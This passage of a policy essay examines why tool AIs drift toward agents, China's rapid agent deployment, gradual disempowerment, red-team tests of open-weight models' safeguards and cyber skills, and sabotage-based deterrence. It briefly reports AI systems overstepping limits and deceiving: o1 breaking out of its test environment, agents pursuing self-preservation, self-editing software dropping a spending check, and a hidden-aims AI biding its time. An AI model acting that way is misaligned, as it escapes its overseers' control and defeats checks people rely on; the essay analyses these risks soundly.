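Gwern expects the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His essay mainly responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

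Gwern first argues that people will choose an agent over a tool whenever the agent is good enough, because they want results more than advice. A driver would rather arrive than have good directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which shares to buy.

Speed also gives a factory reason to remove human approval. Suppose its software takes 30 minutes to produce a schedule and a manager takes another 30 to approve it. If better software produces the schedule in one minute, the process takes 31 minutes with the manager and one without. As the software gets faster, the manager accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the factory gains more by doing without one.

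The manager may also stop contributing much. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's decisions also lose the skill they would need to correct it.

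Gwern then argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a component might fail at some unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. A system that can choose its own tests starts at 50, then tries 25 or 75, and finds the failure temperature to within a degree in seven tests. A system that has to learn from randomly chosen temperatures needs about a hundred. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which took it to professional level, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

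The last step in Gwern's argument is that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. Companies or armies that don't use agents will fall behind those that do. He concludes that a world that uses only tools is unstable, although he allows that laws or fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents or stop it in places.

The economic half of this argument is strong where speed matters and mistakes do little harm, but weaker where a bad decision could do far more harm than losing half an hour of a manager's time. The half about learning is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely. AlphaGo, for example, made millions of choices during training but can only play Go.

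General models may be different, because habits they learn on one task can carry over to others. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a test that wasn't working. Nobody had asked for a model that would do this, but persistence helps with hard problems, so training can encourage it.

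### What businesses and Beijing have chosen

Businesses have adopted agents quickly. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of Chinese enterprises using them rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. In a worldwide survey by the consultancy KPMG, 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems.

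At the telecommunications company ZTE's factory in Nanjing, more than 80 agents decide where on the production line each box should go, and when. At night, one of them moves the materials for the next day's orders closer to the line. The distance travelled to collect materials has fallen from more than 400 kilometres a month to about 160. The supply chain agents alone process more than 9 billion tokens, or fragments of text, every day. Much of this is probably repetition, but reading it all would take tens of thousands of people, so managers can check only samples or results.

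This supports Gwern's view of what users prefer, but also Drexler's view, because ZTE has given dozens of agents separate jobs instead of putting one in charge of the factory. The change has limits, however. Only 24% of the organisations in KPMG's survey reported a return on investment across several uses of AI. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the information industry, told Xinhua that agents are still too unreliable for long tasks, which keeps them out of companies' core operations. He also named data leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as obstacles. Agents may become more reliable as models improve, but a more capable agent with wider access could still leak data or exceed its permissions.

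The Chinese government, like the market, is promoting agents. In May 2026 three agencies issued guidelines that name 19 uses for agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The premier's 2026 work report was the first to mention agents, according to Xinhua's *에이전트 도입 가속화…산업 현장에 진출하는 ‘디지털 직원’* (2026); it does not mention AGI. A new national standard gives agents digital identity cards, partly for security and partly so that more companies will adopt agents, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Beijing also blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

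The May guidelines do limit what agents may decide, and users keep the final say. Developers must separate decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions an agent may take alone, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

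### A factory that keeps adding permissions

Consider an imaginary factory that installs scheduling software and gives it a new permission each year.

| Permission | What the software can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Rearrange jobs in one factory | The machines and stock on site |
| Place orders | Buy from approved suppliers | A list of suppliers and a cap of $50,000 a day |
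| Negotiate | Write to outsiders and agree new terms | Whatever people notice and veto in time |
| Rewrite its own code | Change how it does everything else | Only controls that it can't edit |

When the software starts to place orders, it becomes more autonomous but hardly more general. The owner can work out in advance that if a fault goes unnoticed for a week, the factory will lose at most $350,000 and end up with a lot of unwanted steel.

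No list of permitted actions can cover everything that negotiating software might do. A supplier may raise any subject, so the software needs a general model, and it has to judge what other people know and want. It can sometimes get a better price by misleading them. It might also promise a supplier exclusive rights, reveal a customer's plans, or settle into keeping prices high with a competitor's agent. The spending cap doesn't help much, because the harmful part of a contract may not be the price. Once the software negotiates, its risk begins to resemble that of a general agent, because it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, if only at a modest level.

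Letting the software rewrite its own code makes the danger larger and harder to reverse. Suppose the factory tells the software to reduce delays. The spending check holds up urgent orders, so a version of the code without the check will score better. A search for improvements is likely to find that version, even if the software has no malice or wish for power.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think Americans exaggerate such dangers, because people can always limit computing power, credit and access, or switch a system off. This is a good answer for the factory if the software can't change the limits itself. A cap that the bank enforces will survive any change to the factory's code. But software that can negotiate can also write to the finance department and argue persuasively for a higher cap.

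Even with all four permissions, this software is not AGI, and one factory is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The example matters because no one at the factory decided to build a general agent. The Chinese guidelines encourage agents for production scheduling, bidding on contracts and writing software. Each project is sensible by itself, but a company that combined them would give its software most of the permissions in the table.

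### The general model underneath

A company that wanted AI for a particular task once had to collect data and train a model for it. AlphaFold is still a model of that kind. Developers now build most new business tools by giving a general model instructions, documents and access to other software. This is cheaper, because one expensive training run can serve thousands of uses, and the tools handle requests in ordinary language better. Wang Guoyin, an employee of the dairy company Mengniu who had never learned to program, built a tool for diagnosing sick cows by giving an agent platform veterinary books and his own experience. The company says the tool has cut the time to assess a case on a farm from a day and a half to two hours.

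China's plans assume this dependence. The industry ministry (MIIT)'s *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026) calls for 1,000 industrial agents by 2027 and for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. The first technical task in the May guidelines is to keep improving general models. Zhong attributes much of the spread of agents to better models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax.

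An applied programme therefore depends on frontier research, whoever does it. China can do that research itself, learn from American models, or combine the two. Its businesses also help pay for the research, and each better model lets them give their agents longer tasks. The city of Beijing has gone further with ten measures to promote agents, including vouchers for companies and support for research on models that keep learning and evolve autonomously (Xinhua, *中 베이징, 에이전트 주도 발전 가속화...10개 지원 조치 발표*, 2026). Aguirre would ban AI that can improve itself autonomously.

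However, a programme can rely on past frontier work without needing more of it. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger. An applied programme could in principle stop at today's models and spend decades learning to use them, but a company that stopped would be competing with others that hadn't.

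Shared models also weaken one of Drexler's safeguards, having some services check others. Suppose an ordering agent makes a dangerous mistake in 10% of difficult cases and a checking agent misses 10% of dangerous mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of difficult cases go wrong. If both agents run on the same model and have the same blind spot, the figure could stay close to 10%. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that a common model can create weaknesses across all of an organisation's agents. ZTE's 80 agents may share such weaknesses even though they do different jobs.

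### An AI that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposes building AI that is intelligent and general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would help people understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Their case for it begins with experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued aims nobody had given them, such as self-preservation. A Scientist AI could speed up research, including AI safety research, and act as a guardrail for agents that companies build anyway. In the factory, for example, it might estimate the chance that a proposed contract would cause serious harm, and other software could block the contract if that chance was too high.

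The main objection is that such a system is easy to turn into an agent. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in whether the software displays the best action or carries it out, and a programmer can change that in an afternoon. A short program could query a Scientist AI for the next action, carry it out, report the result and repeat. The company would then have the performance of an agent, which it would want for the reasons Gwern gives. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that if people ask a powerful AI for the best plan, the plan may well be to put the AI itself to work, since it is the most useful resource they have.

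This is a serious problem for a Scientist AI that replaces agents, but less so for one that guards them. A guardrail has to recognise agents' dangerous actions, which may be easier than planning good ones, but it doesn't have to outperform agents in the market. It would still cost money and cause delays, so some companies would leave it out unless a rule such as Aguirre's liability scheme made the omission expensive. It would also have to keep up with the agents it checked, so it needs frontier work too.

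### Which applied programmes are safer

The claim that applied AI is safer than AGI is most convincing for models trained for one task, such as predicting protein shapes or finding defects on a production line. These models can fail badly, but they can't take up a new activity. The claim is also reasonable for general models that advise people who have the time and skill to reject the advice. It can be reasonable for agents with bounded jobs too, if something outside the agent enforces their limits, as a bank enforces a spending cap.

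The claim that task-specific AI is safer than AGI applies poorly to a programme that spreads general-purpose agents and lets each user decide what those agents may do. Such a programme may never attempt AGI, but its users will keep granting their agents more permissions as they compete, and every improvement in the underlying model will let the agents do more with those permissions. Misuse is a separate problem, since even a model that takes no actions itself could help somebody make a chemical weapon.

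China's programme contains all of these kinds of AI, and its official targets do not distinguish between them. Under the goal of more than 90% adoption by 2030, an agent that advises a farmer about a sick cow counts the same as one that signs contracts. To judge how much safer the applied side is, an observer would need to know what the agents may do without asking a person, and who can change those permissions.

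## How wide deployment adds to and subtracts from catastrophic risk

Countries and companies that compete on adoption put AI into as many offices, factories and ministries as they can. This could be dangerous even if every AI agent stayed within its permissions, because societies may come to depend on AI faster than they learn to manage it. But a society that uses AI everywhere also sees it fail more often, and so has more reason to build defences.

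### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Votes and boycotts help too, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

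They expect AI to remove the dependence in stages:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most mental work, and firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so markets respond less to what ordinary people want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and use AI for administration and policing. Like states that live on oil money, they have less need to keep their citizens content.
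4. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for more automation.
5. People can no longer influence what happens, and may be unable to compete with AI systems for land and energy.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy things, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

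Competition to adopt AI speeds up this process. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over more functions to AI because countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind. A country without rivals could accept slower growth to keep people in charge, but two countries watching each other's progress would find this harder. A symmetric AGI race would create the same pressure once the sides began using what they had built.

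The weakest assumption in this argument is that people would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, even though new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a worldwide loss of influence less likely.

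But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. Resistance probably works best while the economy still needs the people resisting. Jedlička's alternative is that AI could divide societies into hostile blocs of people who depend on it and people who have lost their livelihoods to it.

The last stage is also uncertain. People could lose most of their influence and still live comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Only the absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, would clearly count as a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths. The process also starts with AI that beats people at most mental work, which is close to AGI, so an applied programme that stopped at today's models would probably not reach that level.

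### Many small failures and one large shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow route to catastrophe that does not require superintelligence. In this scenario, AI causes many harms that society can survive individually, such as convincing fake news, attacks through household devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets. But the harms spread through systems that depend on one another, and each leaves society less able to cope with the next. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

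In her example, set in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and the blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. After years of fabricated news, people distrust each other and the authorities too much to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

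Major failures could accumulate if new ones happen before earlier ones are repaired. If they happen at random, r times a year on average, and each takes T years to repair, the chance of another during a repair is 1 − e^(−rT). The rates in this table are invented.

| Major failures | Time to repair each one | Chance of another failure during the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One every four years | 6 months | 12% |
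| One a year | 6 months | 39% |
| One a year | 1 year | 63% |
| Two a year | 1 year | 86% |

Hasty deployment could make failures more frequent, and it could slow repairs if the people who used to do the work by hand have left. The formula assumes that failures are independent, so it underestimates the risk if one failure can cause another.

Two simultaneous failures would still fall far short of ending civilisation, and the step to permanent collapse is the weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument. Earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic also showed how much a connected world can withstand, since it killed far fewer than 100 million people and most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold for collapse to later research. Until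 that threshold is known, nobody can say whether a particular failure brings collapse closer or makes it less likely by prompting repairs.

### How well the safeguards on Chinese models work

Criminals and terrorists could cause a disaster much sooner by misusing a capable model. In July 2026, CAISI assessed a downloaded copy of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The testers made 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards.

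They then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The tasks had no openly malicious framing, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

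GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, refusing none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two sets of results may differ because GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated intentions, which a real attacker can leave out. Even so, GLM-5.2 did better than one DeepSeek model, which complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*.

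Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks either. In one test, models tried to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

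The simulated network had no active defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone gives it access. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers can't turn these safeguards off.

Stricter refusals would help only up to a point. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can screen requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them privately and remove the safeguards. If the company later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't delete the copies or make people install a safer version. It may not be able to warn the users either, since the House Committee on Homeland Security found much of the American use of Chinese open-weight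 models hard to track.

These tests measure what a model can and will do, not whether it would help a real criminal succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for evaluating misuse as immature, and notes that automated tests capture little of the back-and-forth between a person and a model. Evaluators can also run trials to measure how much a model helps people, but they must use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous tasks.

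In a mixed race, frontier developers create new abilities, and followers spread them within months through open-weight models. A slower frontier would limit misuse because followers would have less to reproduce. Beijing could also restrict open releases, though this would not affect models that are already public. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to be secure and controllable. China has not yet decided how to balance the two, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026).

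### Unreliable AI in weapons, power grids and markets

Accidents are a separate danger. An official who fears a rival may worry that six more months of testing would leave the other side with a better system in the meantime. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push for AI lowers safety standards, and that the damage can spread to civilian systems because military safety engineering sets precedents for them.

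Nuclear forces are the most worrying place to deploy AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that AI could help with tasks such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but warns that some of the risks come from machine learning itself. It recommends that people keep meaningful control over nuclear decisions.

Warning software that checks for incoming missiles once a minute and raises a false alarm only once in a million checks would still produce a false alarm about every two years. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. This is tolerable if officers have time to question each alarm, but much less so if they have given up that time to match a rival's speed. Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions helps only if those humans have time to disagree with the software.

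Failures in power grids and financial markets can spread quickly. Kasirzadeh describes a failed power station that overloads the rest of a grid and a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses. If competing banks rushed to adopt trading agents built on the same model, the agents might all sell at once. A blackout or market crash would be very unlikely to kill 100 million people by itself, but it could push an already weakened society into collapse.

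### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to have much more time than these scenarios suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, which happen at different speeds. They expect the largest effects to take decades. In slides for a talk, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Companies have to make products reliable, train staff and reorganise work, while governments have to adapt their laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and a growing share of jobs to consist of overseeing AI.

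They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes could do serious harm. When they examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone would commit another crime, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals could stop using the tool and go back to relying on doctors. If AI spreads slowly, most failures should come to light while people can still correct them this way.

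The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still lack good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and this use has mostly bypassed their institutions. The paper also points out that people don't always learn from failures. In 2025 xAI released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which began to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people kept relying on it.

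Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI diffuses slowly. Companies have adopted AI agents quickly, but most have not yet reported a return across several uses of AI, which suggests that reorganising around AI takes much longer than adopting it. Slow diffusion therefore still describes hospitals and factories fairly well, but not AI companies, which already use their own models to speed up research.

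Slow diffusion also offers no protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise an institution before causing harm. They rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available to download for years, but defenders used them too, and software became more secure. Somebody planning a biological attack needs information, materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

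Kapoor and Narayanan prefer these defences to restrictions on models, which a cheaper training method could make useless. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI can do. Combining the two seems wiser for the worst kinds of misuse, where it may be too late to repair a defence after it fails once. In a guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience for more diffuse harms too. Resilience could help against the collapse Kasirzadeh fears, because faster repairs make failures less likely to overlap.

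However, slow diffusion can also hurt defenders. A hospital may take years to buy and install better security software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk, and that the US government has done too little to protect them.

### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers how long defenders have before dangerous AI abilities spread. She observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous ability away from criminals indefinitely would therefore require increasingly intrusive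 surveillance.

Toner suggests that society should instead use what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when experts can clearly foresee the ability and when it becomes widely available. Governments could use this time to help power companies improve their security, for example, or to stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Better forecasts would make the buffer start earlier, and delays in releasing open-weight models would make it end later.

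The number of months society is exposed equals the months it needs to build defences minus the months of buffer. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Months needed to build defences | Warning before frontier models have the ability | Further months until open models have it | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Open releases come three months later | 18 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
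| Experts give four more months' warning | 18 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Defenders work faster | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| AI progress becomes twice as fast | 18 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

In cybersecurity, open models trail frontier models by only four to seven months, according to a UK AISI estimate reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. That estimate comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap is somewhat longer for extended attacks. A capable open model may also need expensive hardware at first, which would keep it out of some criminals' hands for a while.

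A few months is enough time to fix a known flaw in a browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals or build new vaccine factories. Those projects have to start before anyone can be sure the threat is real. Toner foresaw this problem, writing that if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances." She does not propose buffers as protection against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

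At the pace of AI development in 2026, adaptation therefore works only if it starts earlier, because a country that waits for an attack before funding defences will usually be too late. It is still a better answer to misuse than trying to keep dangerous abilities secret for ever.

### What deployment can teach

Deployment is very good at revealing common faults. If a product is used a million times a day and a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, engineers will see it about 100 times a day. They can find the cause, try a repair and check whether it works.

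Rare disasters provide much less information. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, the world would have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 1% a year, that chance would be 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which figure was right, even though one is five times the other.

| Danger | How wide deployment adds to it | How much deployment teaches |
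|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors by assistants and agents | More people rely on them | A great deal, because errors are frequent and usually repairable |
| Ordinary cyberattacks | More people can carry them out | A lot, if victims report attacks and defenders can afford repairs |
| An engineered pandemic | More people get expert help | Little, because the first success could be the catastrophe |
| A false nuclear alarm | People may have less time to check | Something from near misses, but nothing useful after a launch |
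| Gradual loss of human influence | Institutions need people less | Little, because each step can look like a success |
| An AI system that hides its aims | It gains access to more systems | Little, if it behaves well until it has a real opportunity |

Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages of gradual disempowerment to bring economic growth and better public services, so there may be no accident to investigate and learn from. A government would instead have to measure what people were losing, for example by tracking how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them.

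Small failures can alert people to the risk of much larger ones. The swarm attack involving Hugging Face, for example, did little damage but helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. So far, the response has been mostly voluntary measures. A warning reduces the danger only if people act on it, which is harder when they fear that a rival won't slow down.

A race only to deploy AI would keep most of the benefits of learning from its use. Companies would find faults in models whose abilities were no longer growing quickly, and defenders would have time to catch up with abilities that were already public. Poor safeguards and careless use would still cause harm. When companies also race to build more capable models, they learn similar lessons, but the models those lessons apply to keep changing.

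The front-runner would also probably use its first AGI internally before selling it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be among the most important early users of advanced AI, because they can use it to build its successor. Years of experience with agents in factories and hospitals would be little help in predicting how an AGI would behave when building the next system.

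## Whether the prospect of AGI invites sabotage or war

If the first AGI helps its owner build the next one, a country half a year behind may never catch up. A government that expected this might sabotage the leader's programme, or even go to war, while it still could. In a mixed race, where one side pursues AGI and the other concentrates on applying AI, the second side is behind partly by choice. Whether it would resort to sabotage or war depends largely on what it thinks the leader could do with AGI.

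### Why a state might attack first

Political scientists call an attack preventive when a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The government expects a large shift in power. In this case, it thinks AGI will soon give its rival far better weapons, cyberattacks and defences.
2. The rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its new power. It may be sincere today, but nobody could enforce the promise once the balance had shifted.
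3. The window for action is closing. Sabotage that would work this year may fail next year, when the rival has AI-designed defences.

The political scientist James Fearon formalised the second step in a 1995 article on the causes of war. All three steps depend on beliefs, so a government can go to war on this reasoning even if it is wrong about the first step.

Suppose the lagging government thinks there is a chance d that the leader will gain decisive power and use it, which would cost the laggard L. An attack would prevent this with probability s, but would start a nuclear war, costing W, with probability w. The attack removes an expected loss of s × d × L and adds one of w × W, so it looks worthwhile when

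d > (w/s) × (W/L).

The probabilities in this table are invented. The last two columns show how likely the government must think domination is before it attacks.

| Attack | Chance it works | Chance of nuclear war | If nuclear war is three times as bad as domination | If the two are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Large cyberattack | 40% | 5% | 38% | 13% |
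| Missile strikes on data centres | 60% | 30% | Never worthwhile | 50% |

Covert sabotage could tempt a government that thought domination fairly unlikely. Open war would tempt only a government that thought domination much more likely, or one that considered it nearly as bad as nuclear war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that China or the United States would go to war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless computer research. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the danger of war would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

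The country leading the race to AGI may also be the one to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, whereas a rival trying to prevent the monopoly would have had to act earlier, based on a forecast.

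An applied programme can also make an attack less attractive. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to make better use of the technology. China would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but not to destroy them, because it would lose the research it hoped to copy.

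### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could promote stability. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. If every government knows this, none should try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

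Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites two other precedents, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. None of the three targets, except possibly North Korea, had nuclear weapons when the sabotage began, so these cases provide little evidence of what China or the United States would tolerate.

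Rivals must know enough about each other's projects to recognise a dangerous one. Spies already provide some of this information. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to add verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

The projects must also stay vulnerable, as they are for now. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments against hardening their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

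Finally, sabotage must not escalate into war. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI work they would not tolerate and how they would respond, starting with limited covert interference and leaving physical attacks for last. The clearest red line in the proposal is "intelligence recursion", in which huge numbers of AI systems develop the next generation without human researchers.

### Objections and replies

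A red line is useful only if governments can tell when a rival crosses it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none would justify an attack. In July, Anthropic estimated that 12% of its research computing went to AI-driven research. If that share rose by a few percentage points a month, for example, Beijing would have no obvious moment to act.

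Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is obvious, while a rise in the share of research that is automated is hard to see from outside. David Abecassis, another critic of the proposal, worries that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put that transition at months or years.

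Poor visibility, the main complaint in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, could also cause a government to attack too early. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other's work for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM would reduce it by getting governments to talk and inspect. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine of attacking on certain signals makes a misread signal much more dangerous unless the inspections come first.

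The threat may not be credible either. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies could rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and that China might rather risk American domination than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to be open or permanent to deter. Their reply is more convincing for mild sabotage, which could only delay a well-funded programme.

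The threat of sabotage may not deter a determined country. Mazarr and his colleagues observed that a government that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem because a country that refrains from attacking keeps its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state might race regardless, but argue that it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. They also expect the threat to steer developers away from the riskiest methods.

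If the United States races to AGI while China concentrates on applying AI, their threats to sabotage each other's AI are unequal. If each destroyed the other's frontier data centres, the American programme would lose far more. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might happily make such a trade, as a chess player gives up a rook for a queen. To deter China, Washington would therefore have to threaten something besides Chinese AI, which raises the risk of escalation.

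### Restraint and resilience

Critics of MAIM have proposed ways to make an attack less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use AI to "trample" them. Even a modest increase in their confidence might keep them from going to war. Mazarr suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, although he admits that promises alone would not achieve much.

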